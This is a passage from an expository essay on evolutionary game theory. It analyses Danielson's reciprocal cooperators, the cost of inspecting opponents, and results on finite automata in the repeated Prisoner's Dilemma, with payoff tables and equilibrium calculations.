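But conditional cooperators do better than defectors whenever there are more conditional cooperators than unconditional ones. The defectors then die out without anyone having to exploit the unconditional cooperators. Danielson's argument is stronger over the long run. Once the defectors have gone, conditional and unconditional cooperators both get 3 from every meeting, so chance alone could raise the number of unconditional cooperators until defectors could invade again. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by giving unconditional cooperators nothing.

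Philipps accepts that people do argue this way about law and politics, but he thinks the argument is indefensible when applied to people instead of rabbits. It then becomes a recommendation to eliminate the weak so that the wicked have no prey. Writing in Germany in the early 1990s, he gives the example of removing asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He also compares the argument to Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury. As Philipps tells it, Bentham thought usurers did society a service by shaking people out of their sluggishness, like pikes among carp. Under the influence of such ideas, Germany's criminal code of 1871 originally left out usury, though legislators soon added it.

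I think Philipps has the better of this exchange, in that Danielson's reply doesn't meet the charge.

Gauthier objected to how the reciprocal cooperator treats harmless people, but an evolutionary test measures only which agents last. The harmless people in the example also fare worse under Danielson's remedy, averaging 1.5 instead of 2.4.

Philipps finds another unflattering resemblance, between the reciprocal cooperator and a bully in the game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash, which is mutual defection, is the worst outcome for both, so a player does best by being tough with opponents who give way and giving way to those who are tough. An ordinary bully follows this policy, and a slightly more sophisticated one is also tough with ordinary bullies. Written as a level 2 rule, the more sophisticated bully's policy differs from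 the reciprocal cooperator's in only one case out of four, because the bully gives way to unconditional defectors.

### When two reciprocal cooperators meet

Philipps also questions whether the reciprocal cooperator is as rational as it looks. When it meets one of Gauthier's conditional cooperators, it can safely cooperate first, because it knows the other will follow. But when two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely go first, because each knows the other would exploit a partner whose cooperation it had already secured.

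Danielson's working version does cooperate with itself, so he must have added something to the bare rule. Philipps says Danielson proposed a restricted form of reciprocity for such cases. Philipps suggests more broadly that two players with the same rule should cooperate whenever the rule doesn't settle what to do. He calls this default "birds of a feather flock together" and admits that it is morally ambiguous, since crooks can follow it too.

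This addition matters because if two reciprocal cooperators defected against each other, each would get 1 from the meeting instead of 3. The reciprocal cooperator's total would fall from 12 to 10, the same as the conditional cooperator's. In a population of mostly reciprocal cooperators, it would do far worse than a conditional cooperator, because it would get 1 from nearly everyone it met while the conditional cooperator got 3.

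Philipps adds that bargaining takes time. He cites Max Weber's observation that American department stores boosted capitalism by offering goods at the lowest feasible price, so customers had no reason to haggle. A merchant who tests every customer to see who will accept a bad price may lose time worth more than the extra money he makes.

### What the reading costs

The scores so far include no charge for reading an opponent. Danielson devoted a chapter of *Artificial Morality*, "Information and Its Costs", to the subject, but Philipps, MacDonald and Orr don't discuss it. The calculations below are based on the score table, not on Danielson's chapter.

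The two discriminating programs need different amounts of information. A conditional cooperator checks only whether its opponent would cooperate if the program itself did. A reciprocal cooperator checks this too and, if the answer is yes, must also check whether the opponent would cooperate even if the program did not. Philipps makes the related observation that Gauthier's rule fits on level 1, while Danielson's needs level 2.

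The effect of a charge depends on whether it covers the whole inspection or each question separately. With a fee of 0.4, the totals against the four opponents become:

| | No charge | 0.4 for each opponent read | 0.4 for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unconditional defector | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 12 | 10.4 | 9.2 |

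The reciprocal cooperator stays in front in both cases, though by less when it pays per question. It asks seven questions in its four meetings, two in each except the one with the unconditional defector, where a "no" to the first question ends the questioning. The conditional cooperator asks four. The unconditional defector takes the lead when the fee exceeds 1 per opponent or about 0.57 per question.

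But the unconditional cooperator has the lowest score, so in an evolving population it would be the first to disappear. Without it, the reciprocal cooperator has nobody to exploit and gains nothing by asking its second question. If each question costs 0.4, the totals against the three remaining opponents are 5.8 for the conditional cooperator, 5.0 for the reciprocal cooperator and 3 for the unconditional defector. The conditional cooperator does as well as the reciprocal cooperator in the game and pays less for information, so it will replace the reciprocal cooperator at any positive price per question. If a single fee instead covers the whole inspection, the two tie.

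As conditional cooperators take over and defectors die out, asking the first question also stops bringing any benefit. An unconditional cooperator could then return and get 3 from each conditional cooperator without paying for any information. In this tournament, only reciprocal cooperators punish such free-riding on inspection. With no defectors left and each question costing 0.4, they can keep unconditional cooperators out as long as they make up more than about 13 per cent of the population. But while doing so, reciprocal cooperators pay for two questions and conditional cooperators pay for only one, so the number of reciprocal cooperators tends to fall.

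If unconditional cooperators return, reciprocal cooperators can exploit them again. If there are no defectors, the second question is worth asking once unconditional cooperators make up more than 20 per cent of the population, since exploiting one gains an extra 2 and the question costs 0.4 each time. So the program that wins Danielson's tournament when information is free may do well only from time to time when information has a cost.

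### Competition among cooperators

Orr reports that in his own chapter of the 1998 collection, Danielson later let strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies, much as genes recombine, whereas in ordinary tournaments the unsuccessful ones die out.

Four years later Danielson studied what happens when different kinds of reciprocal agents compete. The economist David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments, because people also respond to how altruistic others seem. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan then gave a general account of the reciprocal preferences that can survive evolution. They found that many kinds could, but conjectured that fewer would survive if the different kinds competed with each other.

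Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, tested this conjecture with agent-based models, which are simulations of many individual agents interacting. The agents could differ in their reciprocal preferences, and they played a variety of games. He found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but didn't guarantee them. Three patterns emerged from the competition:

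- In some cases the agents raced for what he calls the "moral high ground".
- In others their preferences kept changing in unstable cycles.
- When he gave the agents reciprocal mechanisms, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

The hierarchies are the most awkward result for the argument of *Artificial Morality*. In the score table, reciprocal cooperators exploit only unconditional cooperators and cooperate with everyone else who is willing, but in the later simulations cooperators exploited other cooperators. Danielson concluded that if reciprocity is a basic mechanism of cooperation, the interactions that evolve around it will probably be complex, less than optimal and hard to change.

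He also came to see his early project differently. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality*, Danielson writes that early work in the field, including his own book, expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible to solve in game theory, such as cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers had a more modest aim. Game theory allows many stable norms in repeated games, so they tried to explain how a society ends up with one of them. Danielson also recommends asking which of many simple, poorly informed agents evolution would select, because this can be easier than working out what a perfectly rational and fully informed agent should do.

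## Why unconditional cooperators undermine costly inspection

In a population of conditional cooperators, an unconditional cooperator gets 3 from every meeting and pays nothing for information. It never defects, but it free-rides on the others' inspection. A model with only three types of agent shows how this undermines inspection. The model is a new calculation from the standard payoffs, although evolution researchers have studied the same payoff table in a different setting.

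### Three types and a fee

Each agent is an unconditional cooperator, a defector or a conditional cooperator. Agents meet at random, play once and can't choose their partners. At every meeting a conditional cooperator pays c to find out what the other agent will do. The row agent's payoffs are:

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
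| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 − c | 1 − c | 3 − c |

If everyone is a conditional cooperator, every check finds a cooperator and everyone gets 3 − c. An agent that cooperates without checking gets 3, because its partners still check it, see that it will cooperate, and cooperate. So a population of conditional cooperators is not an equilibrium for any positive c, however small.

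The first unconditional cooperators, who free-ride on others' inspection, do no damage. If u is their share of the population, a defector who enters gets 5u + (1 − u), or 1 + 4u. With c = 0.2, conditional cooperators get 2.8, so a defector does worse than they do until u reaches 45 per cent. But unconditional cooperators still get 0.2 more than conditional ones at that point, so their share can keep growing past it.

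### The mixture

Now let d be the share of defectors. The average payoffs are:

- 3 − 3d for an unconditional cooperator
- 1 + 4u for a defector
- 3 − 2d − c for a conditional cooperator

The three types can coexist in equilibrium only if these are equal. Start with the two kinds of cooperator. Checking helps an agent that would otherwise cooperate only when its partner turns out to be a defector, in which case it gets P instead of S. The value of information is therefore d(P − S), and it equals the fee when

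d = c/(P − S).

With the standard payoffs this is just d = c. Setting the defector's payoff equal to the unconditional cooperator's then gives

u = [(R − P) − (R − S)c/(P − S)]/(T − P),

which is (2 − 3c)/4. The remaining agents, a share of (2 − c)/4, are conditional cooperators.

At c = 0.2 the population is 20 per cent defectors, 35 per cent unconditional cooperators and 45 per cent conditional cooperators, and every type gets 2.4. Other fees give:

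| Fee | Defectors | Unconditional cooperators | Conditional cooperators | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 46% | 49% | 2.85 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 45% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 1.2 |

A higher fee hardly changes the share of agents that check. It mostly replaces free-riders with defectors.

Every agent's payoff is 3 − 3c, so each loses three times the inspection fee compared with full cooperation, including agents that never pay the fee. Most of this loss comes from defection. At c = 0.2, the average agent loses 0.6, of which 0.09 is spent on inspection (45 per cent of agents pay 0.2) and 0.51 is lost through defection.

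Frank's mixture works in a similar way, but partner choice made a check worth three times as much to his cooperators, so the same fee would result in a third as many defectors in his model.

The mixture disappears when c exceeds two thirds. At that value, the share of unconditional cooperators reaches zero and everyone's payoff has fallen to 1. Conditional cooperators could bear a fee of 2 if they were sure to meet each other, so the possibility of free-riding cuts the maximum fee to a third of that.

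The same numbers apply to a single meeting between two players who randomize. If each submits an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.35, a defector with probability 0.2 and a conditional cooperator with probability 0.45, neither can gain by changing these probabilities, and each expects a payoff of 2.4. Costly inspection can therefore support a good deal of cooperation, provided the players somehow reach this equilibrium and stay there.

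### Two worse equilibria

Universal defection is an equilibrium at any fee c, because a defector among defectors gets 1, while a lone conditional cooperator gets 1 − c and a lone unconditional cooperator gets 0.

When the fee c is below two thirds, there is also an equilibrium with no unconditional cooperators, in which a share c/2 of the agents check and the rest defect. At c = 0.2, 10 per cent are conditional cooperators and 90 per cent are defectors. Everybody gets 1, so the conditional cooperators' gains from meeting each other only just cover their fees. This equilibrium is a tipping point, because conditional cooperators do better than defectors and spread if their share is slightly above 10 per cent, and die out if it is slightly below.

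To see which equilibrium a population would reach, suppose that types with better scores become more common. The usual model is the replicator equation, in which a type with share x and payoff f grows at the rate

x(f − φ),

where φ is the average payoff in the population. Take the mixture at c = 0.2 and add a few defectors. Checking is now worth more than it costs, so conditional cooperators gain on unconditional ones. Defectors then have fewer victims and decline. When they fall below 20 per cent, checking is no longer worth the fee, unconditional cooperators recover, and defectors come back after them.

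These swings grow over time. Near the mixture, the two eigenvalues that govern small disturbances have a sum of c(2 + c)/4 and a product of c(2 − c)(2 − 3c)/4. The sum and product are both positive at every fee c below two thirds, so the population moves away from the mixture. At c = 0.2 it spirals outward, and each swing is about 2.7 times as large as the last.

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) shows where the spiral ends. It analyzes this payoff table, with the same standard payoffs, for a repeated game in which tit for tat takes the place of the conditional cooperator. If two players meet infinitely often, the first round doesn't affect the average, so tit for tat gets 1 per round from a defector and 3 from a cooperator, minus a cost for interpreting the other player's moves. With any positive cost, however small, defectors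 take over. With no cost, the population almost always ends up as a mix of tit for tat and unconditional cooperators, with no defectors.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that evolve preferences: in a single game, complexity costs select for a strategy that always takes the same action. But an agent that faces many games may need a separate rule for each. If the complexity costs of those rules are high enough, maximizing one utility function that gives weight to others becomes stable again. The three-type model has only one game, the setting that most favors a fixed action.

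### Tit for tat with a complexity cost

The best-known study of this cycle had a less pessimistic result. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) modeled a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit for tat. Only tit for tat carried a complexity cost. The population was finite, so luck affected which strategies spread, and each strategy had the same small probability of mutating into either of the others.

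The population cycled from defectors to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors. Universal defection was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which anyone who changes strategy does worse. Yet Imhof and colleagues found that the population could spend almost all its time at tit for tat.

Repetition makes the cost easier to bear, because one fee now buys protection for a whole series of rounds. In a game of m rounds, tit for tat is exploited in the first round and saves P − S in each of the others. By the same reasoning as before, the cost is worth paying once the share of defectors passes

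c/[(m − 1)(P − S)].

If a fee of 0.2 covers ten rounds, that is about 2 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the one-shot game.

A finite population can also escape universal defection by chance. In the one-shot model with c = 0.2, conditional cooperators must make up about 10 per cent of the population before they can spread among defectors. In a population of 20, three are enough, and a few lucky mutations could produce them, but a population of a million needs about 100,000. The replicator equation treats the population as infinite, so it rules out this kind of escape.

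Chance probably also helps explain why the cycle lingers at tit for tat. A single unconditional cooperator that appears there has an advantage of only c, so it will often die out by chance before it can spread. A defector among unconditional cooperators has a much larger advantage, since it gets 5 when everyone else gets 3.

### What mutation changes

Mutation can keep cooperation going even in an infinite population. Imhof and colleagues found stable cycles in such populations for some combinations of cost and mutation rate. Toupo and colleagues then asked how much mutation the cycles required. They let only one strategy mutate, and only into one other. Stable cycles appeared in all six possible cases, including at arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates.

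In one of their runs, tit for tat cost 0.04, and defectors turned into unconditional cooperators with a probability of 8 per cent. Defectors were nearly absent for most of the cycle and returned only in brief spikes, even though these changes gave them more cooperators to exploit.

Toupo and colleagues suggest reading mutation as experimentation, where people occasionally try something other than what is currently working best. If so, their result is encouraging, because people do experiment. But the population in the run just described could have ended up close to universal defection if it had started somewhere else. When every strategy can mutate into every other, populations from any starting point enter the cycle at some costs and mutation rates, while at others almost every population ends up close to universal defection.

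García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that the three-strategy model gives cooperation an unfair advantage. Two of the three strategies are cooperative, so when payoffs only weakly influence who reproduces, cooperators are common partly because the modeller included more kinds of them. Their remedy is to include all eight strategies that can be built from a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. They found modestly less cooperation with this larger set.

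The pattern of mutations made a bigger difference. In their earlier paper, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) wrote each of the eight strategies as three binary digits and let each mutation change only one digit. Tit for tat is 001 and unconditional cooperation is 000, so one mutation turns tit for tat into unconditional cooperation. Unconditional defection is 111, so getting back to tit for tat takes two. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit for tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions. Under the one-digit rule that range shrank sharply, and defectors overtook tit for tat at much weaker selection. Neither result involved a payoff penalty for tit for tat's complexity.

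I wouldn't put much weight on the finding that a population can spend nearly all its time at tit for tat. The cycle itself looks more robust, since it needs only a small advantage for agents that don't check. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) gives a more general result for repeated games with small complexity costs. When everyone defects, newcomers can spread only if they exceed a minimum share of the population, called an invasion barrier. None of the more cooperative equilibria can resist an indirect invasion, in which one newcomer spreads and makes it possible for another to invade. In the three-type model, the unconditional cooperator is the first newcomer and the defector is the second. Average cooperation over time can still be above zero, because populations can leave an equilibrium and return to it.

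### Exploiting those who don't check

Suppose that reciprocal cooperators take the place of the conditional cooperators. They also pay to inspect, but they defect against anyone who would cooperate regardless. If c is the total cost of an inspection, the payoffs become:

| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 0 |
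| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 − c | 1 − c | 3 − c |

In a population of reciprocal cooperators, everyone gets 3 − c. An agent that saves the fee by always cooperating gets 0, and one that saves it by always defecting gets 1. Neither change raises the agent's payoff if c is at most R − P = 2, so among these three types, universal inspection is an equilibrium at up to three times the highest fee at which the earlier mixture could persist. It is also stable when c is below 2, because a small group of either other type does worse than the reciprocal cooperators and shrinks.

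Unconditional cooperators do worse than defectors against every type of partner, so they die out in this population and can't become common enough for defectors to survive by exploiting them.

But a reciprocal cooperator must also answer the second question from Danielson's tournament, which here means checking whether the other agent checks. If an agent can test a program only by seeing how it responds to a given action, it needs two tests to answer both questions, one with cooperation and one with defection. When two reciprocal cooperators meet, each needs both answers, so changing the order of the tests doesn't reduce the number they must run.

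If each test lowers an agent's payoff by c, two tests lower it by 2c, so a population of reciprocal cooperators does better than universal defection only when c is below 1, half the limit for a single test. Reciprocal cooperators still do better than the mixture of defectors and the two other kinds of cooperator, even though they all test twice and agents in the mixture test once or not at all. Each reciprocal cooperator gets 3 − 2c, while everyone in the mixture gets 3 − 3c. When c is 0.2, these payoffs are 2.6 and 2.4.

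### When all four types are present

An agent can also save money by skipping the second test. Among reciprocal cooperators, who get 3 − 2c, a conditional cooperator gets 3 − c. Conditional cooperators therefore spread, and unconditional cooperators can then return, as happened in Danielson's tournament once each question had a price.

With all four types available, there is an equilibrium with no defectors. Unconditional cooperators make up c/2 of the population, reciprocal cooperators make up c/3, and the rest are conditional cooperators. When c is 0.2 per test, the shares are 10, 7 and 83 per cent, and everyone gets 2.8. A defector would get only 1.4, because it would meet few agents it could exploit.

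This mixture is better than either the earlier one or a population of reciprocal cooperators, and only about one agent in fifteen needs to be what Gauthier called a moral monster. These agents limit the number of free-riders, and the conditional cooperators keep out defectors.

Under the replicator equation, populations also move away from this equilibrium, though more slowly. At 0.2 per test, the swings grow by about 12 per cent each cycle. When reciprocal cooperators are scarce, unconditional cooperators multiply, and if the swings become large enough, defectors can return.

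When agents must pay for the second test, they face a trade-off. Tolerating unconditional cooperators is decent and saves a test, but it also allows agents to stop checking, which eventually lets defectors in. Exploiting unconditional cooperators keeps everyone checking, but it harms agents that would never have defected against anyone.

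## Repeated games between simple machines: when costs help cooperation

Computation costs can also protect cooperation, because exploiting a partner sometimes takes more work than cooperating. In a one-shot game, exploitation usually takes less work, since the simplest defector reads nothing. But suppose two players both know they will meet a hundred times. The best time to defect against a partner who retaliates is the last round, when the partner can no longer do so, and a player can recognize that round only by counting. If counting is impossible or too costly, the two may cooperate to the end.

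### Counting to the last round

When both players know the number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect in all of them. The last round is a one-shot game, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues didn't play this way in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Nash, commenting on the experiment, pointed to people's inability to reason backward through a hundred moves.

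Economists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is its starting state. Each state has an action attached, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's move. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, treats such a machine as an abstract description of how a player thinks. Its size is its number of states:

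- An unconditional cooperator has one state.
- Tit for tat has two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.
- A "grim" machine also has two. It cooperates until its partner defects, then moves to its defecting state and never leaves.
- A machine that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives it has four.

A machine that cooperates with a cooperative partner for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth needs 100 states. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state by round 100. Its partner would still be cooperating, so it would keep repeating the same cooperative moves until the game ended.

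Two grim machines that play each other for 100 rounds are an equilibrium if no player may use more than 99 states, and they cooperate in every round. A player who replaces its grim machine with an exploiter can delay the first defection only until round 99. It then gets 5 instead of 3 in that round and 1 instead of 3 in the last, so it breaks even. If it defects earlier, it ends up with less than it would have earned by cooperating. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this as the basic form of Abraham Neyman's 1985 result: in a game of N rounds, cooperation becomes an equilibrium if the machines have at least 2 states but fewer than N.

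### How large the machines can be

Neyman's result also covers machines with plenty of states for counting. The abstract of *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) says that the bounds on complexity can be "very large", and Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, later spelled them out. Take any positive whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds. If both players' limits lie between

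T^(1/k) and T^k

states, there is an equilibrium in which the players randomize over machines and get within 1/k of the mutual cooperation payoff. With k = 3 and a million rounds, the limits can be anywhere from 100 states to 10¹⁸, provided that a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply.

A machine with 10¹⁸ states can easily count to a million, so the equilibrium has to use up those states. The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found a way to do this in 1994, which Yue and Mengrui's *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* describes as a game of exchanging business cards. The players first show each other random sequences of moves, then cooperate for a long stretch, and finally prove that they still remember each other's sequences. If either deviates, the other defects from then on. Remembering uses up states because there are more than a million possible sequences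 of just 20 moves, and the machine must be ready to repeat any of them. A machine that has memorized a long enough sequence has too few states left to exploit its partner. The random moves lower both players' payoffs, but they take up only a small part of the game.

Cooperation remains possible as long as the limit on a machine's size grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, T. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, only one machine has to be under such a limit, provided that both can have at least T states. But *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that if both machines have at least 2^(T−1) states, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. At roughly this size, a machine can have a separate state for every possible sequence of its opponent's moves, so the limit no longer restricts it.

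Predicting an opponent can take just as much memory. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. A machine with n states can keep repeating a randomly chosen sequence of n choices. A large enough machine could learn the sequence and win nearly every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath's results, which Neyman surveys, show that the larger machine's advantage disappears as n grows unless its size grows exponentially with n. To guarantee that it can exploit its opponent, it needs more than about 2ⁿ states.

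These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't predict it. Neyman's more general results are folk theorems, which allow nearly every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, including the payoffs from constant defection. The business-card equilibrium is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this kind of cooperation depends on exhausting the machine with a complicated pattern that would collapse under any noise. Halpern and Pass doubt that such elaborate strategies explain why ordinary people cooperate.

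### Threats that nobody uses

A charge for memory can have the opposite effect from a limit on it. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) considers a game that never ends, so there is no last round to count to. His players care first about their average payoff and, between machines that earn the same average, prefer the one with fewer states. He compares this preference to a tiny fee for every state, including states the machine never enters.

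Two grim machines cooperate forever and get 3 per round, so neither ever enters its defecting state. Either player could switch to a one-state cooperator, which also gets 3 per round and uses one fewer state. Two grim machines are therefore not an equilibrium, and neither are two tit-for-tat machines, for the same reason. This is the same free-riding that occurs with inspection, except that the player drops the threat to punish defection instead of the check.

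Once one player has dropped its threat, the other does best with a one-state defector, which gets 5 per round. The first player can then raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Neither can then improve its payoff alone, so a fee too small to matter in itself has reduced both players' payoffs from 3 to 1.

Rubinstein sees a parallel with institutions and abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly. In his model, a threat lasts only if the machine also uses the threatening state for something else. For example, two players can take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Each machine has a "giving" state, in which it cooperates, and a "receiving" state, in which it defects. It leaves the receiving state only after its partner has cooperated, so a player that refuses to give gets nothing more from its partner. Each machine keeps using both states, and neither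 player can drop one without losing more than it saves.

Under the standard payoffs, players who take equal turns average 2.5 each. Rubinstein proves that in every solution of his model, the players either both get the mutual defection payoff or take turns in this way, though not necessarily equally. In the standard game, this means they either get 1 each or get averages that are both greater than 1 and add up to 5, so they cannot get 3 each.

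### Showing the threat first

Rubinstein's solution is unusually strict because each machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game, so a player can use a state early on and drop it later. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) requires only that neither player could have chosen a better machine at the start, which makes lasting cooperation possible again.

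*Complexity Considerations* describes a machine that defects in the first round and then cooperates. If its partner later defects, it punishes by returning to its opening state, in which it defects. When two of these machines play each other, both use this state in the first round, so neither player can drop it without changing how the game goes.

In that example the temptation payoff is 4, and one opening round of defection is enough. It isn't enough under the standard payoffs, because an unconditional defector, which needs only one state, would get 1 and 5 in alternate rounds against this machine and average 3. If the machines instead open with two rounds of defection and punish for two rounds, the defector's average drops to about 2.33. Two such machines playing each other still average 3 in the long run, because they get 1 in each opening round and 3 in every later round.

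Rubinstein and Abreu also found that the fee rules out most of the payoffs that a folk theorem would allow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' actions must always match or always differ. *Complexity Considerations* explains why with a story about two paratroopers, one who must jump after counting to 100 and another after counting to 101. The second can skip the counting by watching the first and jumping right after him. Similarly, a player can drop a state it uses only to keep time if its partner's behavior already marks the time.

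In equilibrium, therefore, either both players get the same average payoff, between 1 and 3, or they take turns and their averages add up to 5, with each getting more than 1. Averages of 2 for one player and 3.5 for the other are feasible, and both players would prefer them to mutual defection, but no equilibrium produces them.

Letting players randomize over machines removes this restriction. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that the folk theorem then holds even though memory is costly. This fits the earlier one-shot model with three types of agent, in which the mixture's payoff of 3 − 3c approaches the payoff from full cooperation as the inspection cost c approaches zero.

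Program games are closer to Abreu and Rubinstein's model than to Rubinstein's, since players can't switch programs partway through. But if the underlying game lasts only one round, a program can't show its threat before cooperating.

### Charging for memory but not for reacting

Halpern and Pass return to games of known length, but they charge players for memory instead of limiting it. Their players choose Turing machines, which can carry out any computation. Each machine receives its opponent's last move as an input. Tit for tat just repeats that input, so it needs no memory, whereas Rubinstein would charge it for two states.

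Halpern and Pass use harsher payoffs than the standard ones. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator −5. Later rounds count for less, so a payoff in round m is multiplied by δᵐ, with δ below 1. A machine that uses memory incurs a penalty of at least α.

If memory were free, the best reply to tit for tat would be to play tit for tat until the last round, round N, and then defect. The defection gains 2, which is worth 2δᴺ after discounting. But the machine must keep track of the round number, so defecting isn't worthwhile if

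α ≥ 2δᴺ.

Because δᴺ shrinks as the game gets longer, any positive memory cost is enough in a sufficiently long game. With δ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.01, 51 rounds are enough.

A machine without memory could still defect at random, but because it can't distinguish the last round from the one before, it is at least as likely to defect too early as in the last round. Defecting one round early gains 2 and then loses at least 6 when its partner retaliates. Halpern and Pass show that defecting at random doesn't raise the machine's expected payoff if δ is above one half and the game has more than two rounds. Under these conditions, two tit-for-tat machines are an equilibrium.

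If only one of the players pays for memory, there is still an equilibrium with cooperation in every round but the last. The player who pays for memory uses tit for tat, and the other does the same until the last round, then defects.

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by giving people a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the counter changes how people behave, keeping track of the rounds probably took effort. Competitive swimmers already use counters to track their remaining laps.

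Tit for tat survives here partly because it costs nothing. An unconditional cooperator gets the same payoff against tit for tat and costs no less, so nobody gains by switching to unconditional cooperation. As among Danielson's programs, though, unconditional cooperators could still become common by chance alone.

The choice of charge matters a great deal because, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge, a modeller could make any computable strategy an equilibrium by charging enough for all the alternatives. Their explanation of cooperation is convincing only if keeping count is harder than copying the last move. That seems plausible for people, but less so for ordinary software, which can keep count with a single extra variable.

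### When an equilibrium exists

We saw earlier that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when players are charged for randomizing. Halpern and Pass show that it can also lack one without a direct charge. Suppose that only the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that randomizes by tossing coins can't produce three exactly equal probabilities in a fixed number of steps, because t tosses give probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵗ, and one third isn't one. Some fixed move will therefore do slightly better than break even against the program, and a player can find that move within the free steps.

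They also prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomizing is free, under three further conditions:

- The players choose from a finite set of machines that don't themselves randomize, or from random mixtures of those machines.
- The players' private information can take only finitely many forms.
- A computer can calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs.

The proof treats each machine as a single action in an ordinary game, with its cost included in the payoffs. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomize, and a program can then choose machines at random with the required probabilities.

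This affects the earlier mixture of unconditional cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators. All three earn the same against the mixture, so a player who had to pay a fee to draw one at random would do better to pick one without randomizing. A population of fixed types doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to randomize.

### Players with different memories

Most evolutionary models give every player the same memory, but Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) let it vary in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*. Their "memory-1" players remember both players' last moves, "reactive" players remember only the other player's last move, and unconditional players remember nothing. The model subtracts nothing from a player's payoff for using memory. The players play an infinitely repeated game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and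 raises the other's by 1.

Players learn by trial and error. Each starts with a random strategy and from time to time tries out another that its memory allows. It is more likely to keep the new strategy if it pays better. Schmid and colleagues then averaged each player's payoff over a billion learning steps. When cooperating cost 0.5 and payoffs strongly influenced which strategies players kept, the row player's averages were:

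| | Against memory-1 player | Against reactive player |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-1 player | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| Reactive player | 0.142 | 0.114 |

The choice of memory is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player does better with the shorter, reactive memory against either kind of opponent, but two memory-1 players do better than two reactive ones.

Schmid and colleagues explain that players who have fewer strategies to try are quicker to find ways to defect. This matters most when cooperation has a high cost and is hard to establish. At a cost of 0.1, memory-1 players do better than reactive players against both kinds of opponent. At an intermediate cost of 0.2, they do better against a memory-1 player but slightly worse against a reactive one, so either kind of player can persist once everyone is of that kind. When payoffs have only a weak influence on learning, unconditional players do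 best.

Players with shorter memories can therefore do better even when memory is free, and charging for memory would add to their advantage. But these averages measure how well players do while learning, including the time they spend trying out poor strategies. Someone who could submit a finished program might do better with the longer memory. Even then, the longer memory's advantage might be limited. Schmid and colleagues cite an argument by William Press and Freeman Dyson that remembering more than one round brings no benefit against a fixed opponent that remembers only one.

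### Who pays the charge

A charge's effect on cooperation depends on whether it falls mainly on checking and punishing or on exploiting. The table below compares three strategies played against tit for tat in a 100-round game.

| | States | Needs memory beyond its partner's last move | Changes of state during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | No | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | No | 0 |
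| Tit for tat with a last-round defection | At least 100 | Yes | At least 99 |

Halpern and Pass's charge for memory protects cooperation because it falls only on the last-round defector, whereas a fee for every state also falls on tit for tat. If each state costs 0.05 for the whole game, the last-round defector pays at least 4.9 more than tit for tat in order to gain 2, so no player has an incentive to count the rounds. But an unconditional cooperator pays 0.05 less than tit for tat and earns the same against it before fees, so players have an incentive to stop using tit for tat, which removes the threat of retaliation that deterred simpler defectors.

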